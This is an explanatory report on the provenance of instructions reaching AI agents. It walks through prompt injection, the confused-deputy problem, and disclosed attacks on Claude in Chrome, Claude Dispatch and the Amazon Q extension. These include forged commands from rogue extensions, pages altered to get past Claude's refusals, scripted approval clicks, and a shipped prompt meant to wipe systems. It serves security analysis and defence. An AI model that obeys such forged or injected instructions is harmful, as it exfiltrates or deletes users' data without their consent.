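# Tracing Where an AI System's Instructions Come From When Software Sits Between User and Model

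## From a user's request to an action: who adds text along the way

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that the model's output can send an email, change a file or move money. Apart from what the model learned in training, all its information about a task comes from one sequence of text, called the context. An instruction is any text in the context that the model treats as telling it what to do, whoever wrote it. The provenance of an instruction is the record of who wrote it, how it reached the model and what changed it on the way.

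The person who gives an agent a task usually writes very little of the context. The company behind the application adds text, and so do the developers of the code it builds on, the people who wrote the documents the agent looks up, and the firms that carry messages to and from the model. Most of them have good reasons for doing so. But when an agent pays the wrong account, somebody has to work out whose text led to the payment, and often the software hasn't kept the records needed to tell.

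### One request, step by step

In an invented example, Dana works in the accounts department of a small firm. The firm's office agent runs in her browser, searches the firm's mail and makes payments from its bank account. She types "pay the March invoice from our printer supplier". Her request doesn't include the supplier's name, the amount or the account number. The agent has to find these in text that other people wrote, so it couldn't make the payment if a rule required it to act on Dana's words alone.

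Dana has the supplier's customer portal open, and the application sends the page's text along with her request. The supplier wrote most of the page, but a portal can also carry text from advertisers or other customers, as well as text that never appears on the screen. Before the request leaves, Dana's browser extension, a small add-on program with permission to read and change what is in the browser, corrects the grammar and adds a line asking for short, formal answers.

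The application's software development kit (SDK), a package of ready-made code that developers build with, puts the request into the form the model's provider expects. It also adds a paragraph on how the model should format its output and when to retry a failed step. The SDK's maintainers wrote that paragraph, and the developer of Dana's application may never have read it.

The developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, are added next. They state that the agent works for this firm and must ask before any payment above 1,000 euros. The provider can add its own instructions. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) reserves "system" messages for itself and notes that developers may not know these messages exist. Users may also be unaware of the developer's messages.

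Anthropic's developer guide *Tool use with Claude* says the model decides when to call a tool based on the user's request and the tool's description. Anthropic's *Define tools* recommends describing each tool in at least three or four sentences, including when the model should and should not use it, so the description effectively instructs the model. Anthropic's API, the interface through which applications reach the model, builds a single system prompt from Anthropic's opening sentence, formatting rules, the tool definitions, the developer's system prompt and the tool configuration. Many tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to tools and data. Their descriptions come from the tools' servers, which someone unknown to the firm may run.

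The application also inserts stored memory, which consists of notes from earlier sessions. One note names the printer supplier as Hallam Print. The model wrote it in January, summarising either a remark by Dana or an invoice it had read, but the note doesn't show which. The application then sends all of this through a router, which forwards requests to one of several model providers and relays the replies. The router's operator can read the whole context and could change both the requests and the replies.

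The model first outputs a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The application executes the call, which searches the mail, and adds the results to the context. They are Hallam Print's March invoice for 412 euros, with an account number, and a message from a sender the firm does not know. The application sends everything through the router again, and the model outputs a second call, this time to the payment tool, with the payee, the amount, and the accounts to credit and debit. The application checks the call's format and orders the payment with credentials the firm gave it, so the bank sees a valid order from the firm.

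Dana supplied none of the four values in that call. The payee's name came from the memory note, the amount and the account to credit came from the supplier's email, and the account to debit came from a setting the developer wrote into the system prompt.

The table lists the components of this invented agent; real products differ in the details. An "ordinary log" is a saved copy of the messages the application sent and received, including the role tags that mark text as system, user, tool or model. The report covers actual log formats later.

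| Component | Who wrote its text | Does the user see it? | Does an ordinary log keep the author? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser page | The supplier, and anyone else whose text the portal shows | The visible part | No; the text sits inside the user's message |
| Extension | The extension's maker | Usually not | No; its line carries the user's tag |
| SDK | The SDK's maintainers | No | No; it merges with the developer's text |
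| System prompt | The application's developer; the provider may add messages | No | Only the role |
| Tool descriptions | The maker of each tool | Usually not | The tool's name, not its author |
| Retrieved emails | The supplier and other senders | Only if she opens them | The mail tool's name; the sender's address only as text, which a sender can fake |
| Stored memory | The model, from earlier conversations or documents | Sometimes, on a settings page | No |
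| Router | Its operator, if it changes anything | No | No; the application logs what it sent, before any change |
| Tool call | The model | If the application shows a confirmation screen | Yes, but not which texts led to it |
| Payment | The application's software, from the values in the call | Afterwards, on the bank statement | The bank's record names the firm |

Many instructions that users don't see are legitimate. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides the company's rules into hard limits, which neither users nor developers can override, and defaults for things like tone and level of detail, which they can. Developers also have legitimate reasons to give instructions that users don't see. In one Model Spec example, a developer sets up a maths tutor to give hints and withhold full solutions, and the tutor is supposed to keep giving hints even when a student demands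 the solution. Dana's 1,000-euro limit likewise protects her firm, whether or not she knows about it.

Some of these rules never appear in the context because OpenAI trains its models towards them, so even a perfect record of the context would omit part of what governs the model. Another rule is OpenAI's promise that, in its own products such as ChatGPT, it will never intentionally use system messages to compromise the model's objectivity. A user who cannot read the system messages cannot check that. But secrecy alone is weak evidence of abuse, because every request involves instructions the user does not see.

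### What joining the text loses

The application assembles the context from separate parts, such as a file in the SDK, a row in the memory database, and an email with a sender and a date. The assembled text omits details such as each part's source or the email's sender and date, unless somebody writes them in.

OpenAI shows the result in its guide to harmony, the message format of its open gpt-oss models. Each message consists of an opening marker, a short header that gives its role, the content and a closing marker, and the next message follows directly. In the guide's weather example, a single string holds an instruction to be friendly, the descriptions of three functions, the user's question, the model's reasoning, its tool call and the weather function's reply. Software then splits the string into tokens, the word fragments that a model processes.

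When text reaches the model, its role tag is the only remaining record of who wrote it. Harmony has five roles, which the guide ranks in this order for cases of conflict: system, developer, user, assistant (the model itself) and tool. The Model Spec is stricter about the bottom of that list, giving no authority to tool output, quoted text or the model's own earlier messages unless someone higher up has delegated it. A tag therefore records the channel through which text arrived, and the channel determines the text's rank. The stranger's email reaches Dana's agent under a tool tag, so a model that follows the tags has grounds to treat the email as information only. Whether models do follow them is a separate empirical question.

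In Dana's case, five roles cover at least eight authors, even if the router adds nothing, so the tags can't distinguish every author. In harmony, the developer message contains both the developer's own instructions and the tool descriptions, with no field for who wrote which. The Model Spec defines the user role as holding what end users type, but also as "a catch-all" for other data meant for the model. Developers can submit assistant messages that the model never produced. Roles differ between providers, too. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that the Claude API has no tool role. The API puts tool calls and results into user and assistant messages as blocks with their own type, so the block type identifies them instead of the role tag.

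More awkwardly, the application that assembles the context also assigns the role tags, and it can attribute a sentence to the wrong writer. The extension's line about formal answers appears as plain, unquoted text in Dana's message, so under the Model Spec's rules it has Dana's authority. A line about where to send the money would have had the same authority if the extension had added one.

Text can also disappear. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, OpenAI shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know what the model can still see. If Dana had written an hour earlier that nobody should pay Hallam Print until a dispute was over, a similar cut could have removed her sentence, and no tag would have shown that it was missing.

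### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

In a prompt injection, a term dating from 2022, a model follows text from an unauthorised source as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, faults developers for joining their own instructions to untrusted content in a single prompt, then treating the reply as if a firm boundary had kept the two apart. In his example, a recruiter uses a system to score CVs, and one applicant's CV contains a hidden line telling the model to approve it. In Dana's case, the stranger's email might contain a sentence addressed to the assistant that gives a new account number for Hallam Print. If the model uses that number, its call to the payment tool will still be well-formed.

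David C's title compares prompt injection with an older attack in which people typed database commands, written in SQL, into the input fields of web pages. Developers learned to stop it with parameterised queries, which pass the input to the database separately so that it is never interpreted as a command. He argues that a language model has no equivalent, because it only predicts the next token and has no internal distinction between instructions and data. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly. He bases this on how the models work and offers no measurements. His advice for now does not depend on whether a fix is eventually found. He wants developers to rely on ordinary software that limits what the model's output can do.

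A program is a confused deputy when someone gets it to use its authority to do something they lack the authority to do themselves. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users there could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and name a file for its debugging output. Staff had given the compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could save the usage statistics it collected. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, the operating system checked only the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing data.

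Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found none satisfactory. The compiler could not refuse every file in another directory, because users had good reasons to name such files. Checking for the billing file by name would not have been enough, because other files were also sensitive and staff would keep adding more. The code had been correct when it was written and became wrong when the compiler received the extra permission. He thought the trouble was that the compiler had "authority stemming from two sources", its user and its own licence, and no way to state which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but soon had applications that needed more than two.

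His preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user with no right to the billing file would then have no such reference to pass on. The equivalent for Dana's agent would be a payment tool that accepts only a reference to a payee the firm has already approved, rather than an account number copied from an email. This would prevent the diverted payment, but not an inflated amount.

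The compiler is a close parallel, but Tymshare's programmers could find the line of code that wrote the debugging output and give it a different permission from the line that saved the statistics. A model has no separate lines of code for Dana's wishes and the stranger's. David C quotes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Taken literally, the rule would remove the agent's access to the payment tool as soon as it opened its mail, so it could not pay the invoice it found there. A developer who wants to keep both the rule and the task has to split the work between a component that reads the email but cannot pay and another that pays without reading the email.

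### Three questions about a payment

Suppose the payment has gone through and Dana's firm wants an explanation. The firm could be asking who wrote a given text, whether that party was entitled to give the instruction, or which text caused the payment. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

The author of a message may not be entitled to give the instructions in it. For example, Hallam Print, a supplier, might send a genuine email from its own address asking the agent to pay at once and skip the firm's approval step. The firm can know for certain who wrote the email, but the supplier still has no say in the firm's approval rules. The supplier is entitled to state what it charges and where it banks, so entitlement depends on the particular statement as well as the sender.

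Text that a user pastes in or points to can also contain instructions from someone else. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user pastes in an article and asks for help with an email about it, but the article's last line is an instruction to search the user's mail for social security numbers and forward them. The user was entitled to give instructions and sent the text, but someone else wrote that line. In another example, a user tells the assistant to follow the instructions on a company wiki page, which an attacker has altered. OpenAI wants the model to ask for confirmation in such cases before it does anything with serious consequences. That is sensible, but it depends on the model noticing that something is wrong.

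Causation is the hardest of the three to determine from a record. The stranger's forged account number may be in the context while the money goes to Hallam Print's real account, in which case the firm has found an attack that had no effect. Or the payment may go to the wrong company because the January memory note names the wrong supplier, even though every author involved was entitled to write what they wrote. Several texts can also contribute to the same action, such as a tool description that recommends paying overdue invoices promptly and an email that calls the invoice overdue. To establish that one sentence made the difference, someone has to run the model again without that sentence and see whether the action changes.

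## Browser extensions: commands sent to Claude in Chrome

Dana's grammar extension could add a line to her request without breaking into anything, because browsers let extensions change the pages they run on. With the same access, a malicious extension could give an AI agent orders in the user's name. In 2026 three security companies published ways for someone other than the user to command Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's agent for Google's browser. In each case, the product checked where a command came from, but the check could not identify the sender.

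### How a page and two extensions share a browser

A browser turns a web page's text and code into a document made of parts such as headings, buttons and text boxes. The site's own scripts can read and change those parts. An ordinary extension can add its own script, which the browser runs on the sites the extension lists. A grammar checker uses such a script to read the words in a text box. Browsers normally stop a script on one site from reading a page on another, and they distinguish sites by origin, which is roughly the web address a page came from. This separation doesn't keep out an extension's script, because that script runs inside the page.

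Claude in Chrome is also an extension, but it has far more authority than a grammar checker. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, published in August 2026, it can view the user's current page, click links, type text and fill in forms, using the user's existing logins. It runs in a panel beside the page.

When Dana sends a message to a chatbot, the site's script copies the text from the input box and posts it to the AI service, along with proof that she is logged in. If another extension's script fills the box, the site sends the same text with the same proof, so nothing the service receives shows whether a person or a program wrote it. In 2025 the browser-security company LayerX reported that extensions without any special permissions could write into chatbots' input fields.

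An extension "without special permissions" still has to be able to run a script on the chatbot's site, and many grammar checkers and translators ask to do so on every site. In a July report on Claude in Chrome, The Hacker News (2026) therefore advised users to review any extension that is allowed to read or change data on claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site.

The harm a forged message can do depends on what the program receiving it can do. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, made this point about Google's Gemini. Chrome deliberately lets extensions alter the Gemini web page in an ordinary tab, which gives them no special powers. When Chrome loads the same page in its built-in Gemini panel, however, the page can read local files, take screenshots and use the camera and microphone. Unit 42 found a flaw that let extensions alter the page in the panel too.

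Claude in Chrome has similar powers. When Anthropic opened a pilot to 1,000 subscribers in 2025, it said it still had some vulnerabilities to fix before a general release. Its announcement described the danger as prompt injection through websites, emails or documents. In the three disclosures of 2026, the forged text instead arrives as if it were the user's own request.

### ShadowPrompt: any address under claude.ai

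To introduce new users to Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's website could send the extension a ready-made prompt, which Claude would carry out as though the user had typed it. The extension first checked that the message came from claude.ai or one of its subdomains (any address ending in .claude.ai).

Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi Security, found that one of those subdomains ran code Anthropic had not written, a CAPTCHA (a test for telling people from bots) supplied by the company Arkose Labs. A flaw in the CAPTCHA let any other website run its own code at that address and send Claude any prompt from there. The address therefore showed who owned the domain name, but not who had written the code running there or whether the user had asked for anything.

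A user only had to visit a malicious page. In Koi Security's demonstration, the page obtained a lasting access token (a credential that works in place of a password) for the user's Gmail, Google Drive and contacts. The company says an attacker could also have exported the user's chat history and sent email in their name.

Koi Security, Yomtov's company, reported the flaw on 26 December 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. On 15 January 2026 Anthropic released an update that accepted messages only from the exact address claude.ai, and three days later Koi Security found that its attack no longer worked. Anthropic closed the report on 27 January but reopened it two days later, because people with older versions would remain exposed until Arkose Labs repaired the CAPTCHA. Arkose Labs repaired it on 19 February, and a full retest on 24 February found no remaining problems. Koi Security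 advises users to have version 1.0.41 or later. It disclosed the flaw publicly in March, when The Hacker News (2026) covered it, and praised Anthropic's security team for its quick response.

The January repair fixed the vulnerability that Koi Security had found. The extension now trusted one site instead of a group of related sites, but it still decided whether to trust a command by checking which site it came from.

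### ClaudeBleed: other programs on the right site

On 27 April 2026 LayerX told Anthropic that the narrower check was not enough in version 1.0.69 of the extension, released five days earlier. The extension accepted commands from claude.ai, but any other extension that can run a script on claude.ai can also send messages from there. Commands from Anthropic's own code and from another extension therefore had the same origin. LayerX describes the mistake as trusting a message's origin instead of the context in which the code was running. It calls Claude a confused deputy, which was also the compiler's role in the Tymshare case.

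LayerX built a small extension with no declared permissions and used it to make Claude do four things:

- share a file from the user's Google Drive with an outsider
- send an email on the attacker's behalf
- take source code from a private repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store code
- summarise the last five emails, send the summary to an external address and delete the sent message.

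The last of these also removed some of the evidence. A user who checked the sent folder afterwards would have found nothing there.

Claude refused some commands, such as sharing an organisation's Drive files with outsiders. The researchers got past refusals by changing what the page displayed, so that a harmful step looked harmless to Claude. Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, told CyberScoop (*Flaw in Claude's Chrome extension*) that this was the most sophisticated part of the attack, and that monitoring an agent's prompts could not be enough to catch it. Tracing provenance runs into the same problem, because a log of everything Claude saw would contain the altered page, and an investigator reading it might well conclude that Claude had behaved sensibly.

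Anthropic replied to LayerX the next day that the report duplicated an earlier one and that it had already merged a fix. The fix, due in a coming release, removed the part of the extension that received these messages. Anthropic released version 1.0.70 on 6 May. According to LayerX, this version still had the message channel but added approval steps in the side panel before Claude could navigate, interact with a page or summarise its content.

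LayerX acknowledges that a rogue extension could not click those approvals itself, because the panel is isolated from the page. But the approval steps had no effect for users who had turned on "Act without asking", which lets Claude work without stopping for permission. LayerX also found that a malicious extension could start a session much like that mode even when the user had chosen to be asked. It called the fix partial for this reason, and SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Claude Extension for Chrome Exposes AI Agent to Takeover* reported the same. LayerX sells browser security and ran the demonstrations itself, so its language deserves some caution, but its central claim about the missing check fits what Anthropic did next. Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment, so LayerX's timeline is the main public account of Anthropic's side.

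### The simulated click

As part of its response to ClaudeBleed, Anthropic stopped the extension from accepting arbitrary prompts from claude.ai. A message from the page could now only name one of nine tasks whose wording Anthropic had written into the extension. Three are practice exercises for new users, three operate DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three deal with the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. This was a real improvement, as The Hacker News noted, because an attacker could no longer write the command.

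On 21 May, Manifold Security reported the remaining problem in version 1.0.72. The extension started one of these tasks when it detected a click on a particular button on claude.ai. It treated the click as proof that the user wanted the task, but scripts can also produce clicks. Browsers mark whether each click came from a person's device or a script, but the extension did not check this mark.

TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'* describes one of the tasks, which reads the Gmail inbox, identifies promotional messages and clicks their unsubscribe links. In the default mode, a forged click loaded the task into the panel, but the user had to approve it before Claude read anything. In "Act without asking" mode, the task ran at once. On a standard industry scale, Manifold Security rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in "Act without asking"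 mode. The flaw was in the extension, so it worked whether the user had selected Opus, Sonnet or Fable as the model.

This case shows unusually clearly that writing a prompt is different from having permission to run it. Anthropic wrote all of the Gmail task and was entitled to write it, so a perfect record of the text's author would show nothing wrong. But the user's decision to start the task was forged. A provenance record for an agent would therefore have to cover the event that triggered a prompt as well as the prompt's text.

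Manifold Security's second finding concerned the approval mode. The side panel read that mode from the internal address the extension used to open it, and one setting in the address made the panel skip all permission checks. A red banner warned the user, but only after the session had started. Anthropic closed the report as informational, arguing that only the extension produces that address, and only for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended. The Hacker News agreed that outsiders had no direct way to use the setting in version 1.0.80. So the classification is defensible for that version, but a later bug could expose the setting. Only two months earlier, LayerX had described a way into unapproved sessions through the panel's start-up.

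The simulated click is harder to defend. Anthropic acknowledged the report within a day, then closed it because the earlier ClaudeBleed report already tracked the underlying problem. Anthropic said the earlier report "remains open pending a complete fix". Grouping reports that share a root cause is normal, and one thorough fix can be better than several partial ones. But Anthropic marked its internal report resolved before 9 June, and on 7 July Manifold Security found that the two relevant pieces of code in version 1.0.80 were identical to those in 1.0.72. The Hacker News also unpacked version 1.0.80 and found both faults still present. As of 14 July, it could find no patch or advisory from Anthropic. It said nobody outside the company could tell whether "resolved" meant that a fix was coming or that Anthropic had accepted the risk.

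### After version 1.0.80

Anthropic made Claude in Chrome generally available on 26 August 2026 and did not mention any of the three disclosures in its announcement. There appears to be no public report that a version after 1.0.80 fixed the two July findings, and no later test showing that they still work. *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026), published by the Cloud Security Alliance on 4 September, describes "two clean patch cycles in 2026 and no reduction in exposure". "Clean" seems too favorable if the May update was one of them. But Borah's larger point is sound. Vendors can patch bugs, but patches don't change the authority the agent has while it works.

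The August release also lets Claude automatically approve actions that it judges to be safe, unless the user switches this off. A classifier, a model trained to sort inputs into categories, reviews each action before it runs and blocks it if it does not match what the user originally asked for. This is a sensible defence against an email that tries to divert Claude from its task, but it would probably do less against a forged request. If a script had started the Gmail task, the classifier would compare Claude's actions with the script's request, and they would match. It might still block an action it classified as unsafe in itself.

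Anthropic tested attacks that its announcement defines as instructions hidden in web content, so the results don't measure what happens when another program sends instructions as the user. The results for hidden instructions are encouraging. On Anthropic's current set of attacks, sourced from professional testers, 3.8% of those that reached Claude Opus 5 succeeded without extra safeguards. With the classifier and a second tool that scans web content, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5.

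The July severity scores may also need revising. Manifold Security gave the lower score because the default mode required a person to approve the task. If the click flaw remained after the August release, much of that approval would now be left to the classifier.

### What an approval can establish

An approval shows consent only if the user gave it and it refers to the action that followed. Neither condition held in ClaudeBleed. LayerX found that a script could supply the confirmation itself, and that Claude would accept a general confirmation even after asking for a more specific one. LayerX said the software tracked whether it was in an approved state but did not firmly connect that state to a particular action.

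The second failure matters even when every click is real. Suppose Dana approves a payment of 412 euros to Hallam Print and the software stores only that she said yes. If a script then changes the account number, or sends a second payment while the approval still stands, the log will show Dana's approval followed by a payment, but not whether she approved that particular payment. "Act without asking" is the most extreme case, since the user agrees once to a way of working and can't have known what later requests would be.

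The user also has to see a true description of the action. LayerX's altered pages would have made an honest user's approval meaningless, because a button's label no longer matched what the button did. Software that asks for consent should base its description on the action it is about to carry out, including the recipient's address or the amount, rather than on the web page's labels.

Where the user gives approval also matters, as a November 2026 report on a related Anthropic feature illustrates. The feature, Dispatch, lets people send tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop, an application that can run commands on their computer. Weizman reports in *ThisBash Escape*, written for the security company Forever Security, that Dispatch also accepted commands from any signed-in session on claude.ai, so an extension controlling that site could issue them. Claude asked for approval, but the buttons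 appeared on the page that the extension controlled. In the test, Claude installed a harmless package that opened the computer's calculator. Weizman concludes that being signed in does not prove that the user authorised a command.

The researchers say Anthropic accepted that report within five days and closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had found internally. They say Anthropic told them in October that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) noted on 6 November that, according to the help page, some existing customers could still use Dispatch. The researchers believe two other Claude features share the design, but their write-up includes no test of either.

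### Repairs

ShadowPrompt, ClaudeBleed and, later, Dispatch all involved using information about a website or a login to identify a sender. A site's address shows which page a message came from, but not which program on that page sent it or whether a person was using the page. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) similarly explains ClaudeBleed to ordinary users by saying that the extension can't reliably tell the user's request from one that a malicious script makes on their behalf. Checking the address more strictly, as Anthropic did in January, could not have solved that problem.

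LayerX proposes that the extension authenticate the sender of each message. The page and the extension could exchange requests signed with a secret key, or Anthropic could name the extensions allowed to send messages instead of naming a site. A signature would identify the sending program only if other programs can't get the key. If the key is in the page, a rogue extension's script on the same page may be able to read it, or to get Anthropic's code to sign a request on the script's behalf. The key would have to be kept where page scripts can't reach it, and the request would have to originate there too.

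For the July flaw, Manifold Security proposes adding one line of code to reject any click the browser has marked as coming from a script. This would have stopped the attack as demonstrated, but it would establish only that someone clicked, not that they understood what the button would do. For its second finding, the company wants the panel to ignore the setting in the address and always start by asking.

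Until such fixes are released, users can turn off "Act without asking". The Hacker News recommended this in July, noting that it restores the approval step but does not prevent the forged click.

LayerX also wants each approval tied to one specific action and usable only once, so that a script cannot replay it. An attacker could still send Claude a request, but could not use Dana's approval of the March invoice for anything else. This would interrupt users more often, and Anthropic offers "Act without asking" because people dislike interruptions. A developer could require one-time approvals only for high-impact actions, such as sharing private files or deleting mail, and let Claude read and navigate freely. Sharing the Drive file in LayerX's demonstration would then need approval, but a forged request could still have Claude read the inbox.

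## Software kits and tool descriptions: instructions that ship with code

The attacks on Claude in Chrome relied on code from outside the product, but instructions can also come packaged with the application. The developer of Dana's office agent deliberately installed its SDK, which included text the SDK's maintainers had written for the model. Tools also come with their own text, and some fetch it again each time the agent starts.

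### What a framework adds to one line of code

DSPy is an open-source framework for building applications on language models. Developers declare a task's inputs and outputs, and the framework writes the prompt. In the documentation's simplest example, the developer declares "question -> answer" and passes in a question about the capital of France. DSPy turns this into two messages. The system message lists the input and output fields, shows the layout for every exchange, and states the objective, to produce the answer from the question. The user message contains the question, followed by a sentence on which field the reply should start with and which marker should end it. DSPy adds roughly 70 words to the six-word question.

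That closing sentence carries the user's role tag, although the user didn't write it. If the developer supplies worked examples, DSPy presents each one as an earlier exchange, with the sample answer in an assistant message that the model never produced. When a developer defines the task as a short block of code, DSPy takes the objective from the docstring, the comment at the top of the block, even though programmers normally write docstrings for each other.

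The extra text includes markers that make it easy for the application to find the answer in the model's reply. Different formats work better with different models, so DSPy leaves the wording to an interchangeable component. DSPy's *Adapters* explains that if the default component can't interpret a reply, it sends the request again in another format, though the page acknowledges that someone writing new code would rather see the error. One line of code can therefore produce two differently worded requests because of a setting the developer may never have looked at.

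A developer who wants to see the messages can print them with a single command. Husain found this harder with some earlier libraries. His blog post *Fuck You, Show Me The Prompt* (2024) argues for reading the final prompt before adopting any framework. He ran several libraries through a proxy program that recorded everything they sent to OpenAI. One test used Guardrails, which checks the format of a model's output, to ask what pet to get and what to name it. Guardrails added formatting rules and examples. When the reply came back incomplete, it sent a second request that began "I was given the following response", a sentence no person had written for this conversation. An experimental feature of LangChain, another framework, made four calls to solve a puzzle about two jugs. One of its prompts contained a spelling mistake, and Husain doubted that anyone had tested it.

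He didn't object to all added text. In its basic use, a library called Instructor added only a description of the data the developer wanted, which he said was what he would have written by hand. These libraries have probably changed since early 2024, but his method still works because it captures the text that left the machine. The captured text doesn't show who wrote each sentence. To find that out, someone has to compare it with the source code of each library, in the version that was running at the time.

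### The Amazon Q release

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant. Its free extension for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, had nearly one million installs in July 2025, according to *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (Toulas, 2025). That month, Amazon released a version containing an intruder's prompt. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the first report of the incident, quoted the prompt's stated goal, to "clean a system to a near-factory state" and delete files and cloud resources. The cloud resources included storage, servers and user accounts on Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025).

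The extension's source code is public on GitHub, where anyone can propose a change through a pull request. AWS's build service automatically built these proposals, running outsiders' code in an environment that held an access token for the repository. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) acknowledges that the token's permissions were inappropriate. An outsider entitled only to propose changes could therefore gain the power to make them, the same problem Hardy's compiler had with the billing file. In a second bulletin, AWS (2025) reported that the attacker had taken the tokens for two repositories, one of which contained the Q extension.

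Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* traces the next steps through public GitHub records. On 13 July, an account called lkmanka58 put the prompt in a separate file. Twenty minutes later, the account changed the packaging script so that production builds, but not test builds, would pull in that file. Amazon released version 1.84.0 on 17 July. AWS says the release process included the malicious change automatically.

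When a user opened the editor, the extension was supposed to pass the prompt to Q's command-line tool, with settings that let the tool act without asking for permission. Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, an entry in a catalogue of known vulnerabilities, reports that the injected code ran when the extension started. A syntax error prevented it from calling the tool successfully, so by this account no model received the prompt.

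This is also why AWS said the release did no harm. In the first version of its bulletin, AWS wrote that someone had "attempted" an unapproved change and that the issue had not affected end users. Two days later, it revised the bulletin to acknowledge that the malicious code had shipped with the extension but had failed to execute. In a press statement quoted in BeyondMachines' *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code Compromised*, Amazon said it had confirmed that "no customer resources were impacted".

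Corey Quinn, a commentator on AWS, disputed that. In The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach*, he points out that the prompt asked for the deletions to be logged on the victim's machine, where AWS couldn't look. AWS could not have checked its customers' computers, as he says, but it based its conclusion on the code, and if the error blocked the call every time, there was no damage to look for. The error was the attacker's, which should worry customers more. The attacker claimed to have made it on purpose to see whether Amazon would own up publicly, describing the code as "a wiper designed to be defective" in a statement that SC Media repeats. Whether or not that is true, none of Amazon's safeguards had stopped the release.

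AWS discovered the intrusion while investigating a report about the build service from researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0 early on 19 July (UTC), about 31 hours after 1.84.0. Three people reviewed the removal, which Zenity Labs says was unusual for that repository. AWS also withdrew 1.84.0 and asked customers to stop using it, since the inert code was still on their machines. It published its bulletin on 23 July, hours after 404 Media's story. McLaughlin, a reporter at The Information, wrote that if the attacker was testing AWS's openness, AWS had failed.

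Parts of the history are still missing. The attacker told 404 Media about a pull request in late June, but Zenity Labs found no June activity by that account in the repository. It also couldn't establish how the packaging change had reached the main branch, or whether a second account, which had created the side file with harmless content, belonged to an innocent developer. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, asked AWS to publish the pull requests behind the theft. The Stack reported that AWS appeared to be deleting such records from GitHub. AWS may have had a sound reason, such as keeping working attack code out of public view. Although the repository was public and kept a dated history of every change, outsiders could establish only which account had added the prompt.

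One of the safeguards AWS recommended in July 2025 was a filter that lets only trusted contributors start an automatic build. Researchers showed that such filters could be too loose, and AWS (2026) reported in January 2026 that it had since audited all its open-source repositories and found no sign that anyone else had exploited the weakness.

### What a signature covers

People install the Q extension from the Visual Studio Marketplace, Microsoft's online store for the editor. According to Visual Studio Code's *Extension runtime security*, the Marketplace signs every extension at publication, and the editor checks the signature during installation. This check is on by default (Microsoft, 2025). A signature is a value computed from the package with a secret key, so the check fails if anyone later changes even one character of the package.

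A valid signature therefore shows that the user has the same package that the Marketplace published for that publisher. Amazon released version 1.84.0 through its usual process, so the signature covered the destructive prompt too. Microsoft also gives a blue badge to publishers who pass checks, including one on their web domain, but this wouldn't have helped because Amazon really was the publisher.

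AWS's bulletin gives a hash of version 1.84.0, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, which customers can use to find copies of the bad version. The hash works as a warning only because someone had already read the code and found the prompt.

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program, usually with the name, version and supplier of each. Companies use these lists to find out quickly whether they run a component with a known flaw. Here the attacker changed Amazon's own code, so an accurate list would have named the Q extension, version 1.84.0, supplied by Amazon. A more detailed list might include a hash for every file, but a file of prompts would look like any other file. The list would not show who wrote a sentence in that file, whether a model would read the sentence, or whether a reviewer had considered how the model might act on it.

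*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) offers a template for a bill of materials for agents. Such a list would be more useful if it treated each prompt template and tool description as a component with a named author and reviewer. Chu also argues for a theorem that a security control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack at another. Package signing fits this description, since it checks files, while the danger in the Amazon case lay in the prompt's instructions. Early checks are still worthwhile. The Amazon prompt passed through a repository, a build and a release before it could have reached a model, and a reviewer at any of those points might have stopped it.

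Matt Moore of the security company Chainguard told The Stack that protected branches, mandatory signed commits or better-managed credentials might have prevented the attack. A protected branch can require a second person's approval before a change goes in. A signed commit links a change to the holder of a particular key, which is much better evidence of who wrote it than a signature on the finished package. Moore thinks the leaked credential was the real problem and AI was the bait. He seems right about how the attacker got in, and someone with that access could have shipped ordinary malware instead.

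Using a prompt instead of program code does affect review, though. Tools that scan for dangerous code may miss a sentence of English, and a human reviewer has to remember that a model will act on it. Anyone who read this prompt would have seen that it was destructive, but a subtler addition, such as a sentence telling the assistant to prefer one code library over another, could pass for routine editing.

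Signing the extension also doesn't cover the files people open with it. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (June 2026) disclosed that the software underlying Amazon Q's plugins could automatically run commands from a project's configuration files. The user first had to agree to trust the project, but that one agreement covered files they might never have read. AWS identifies versions before 1.65.0 as affected.

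### Descriptions that arrive at run time

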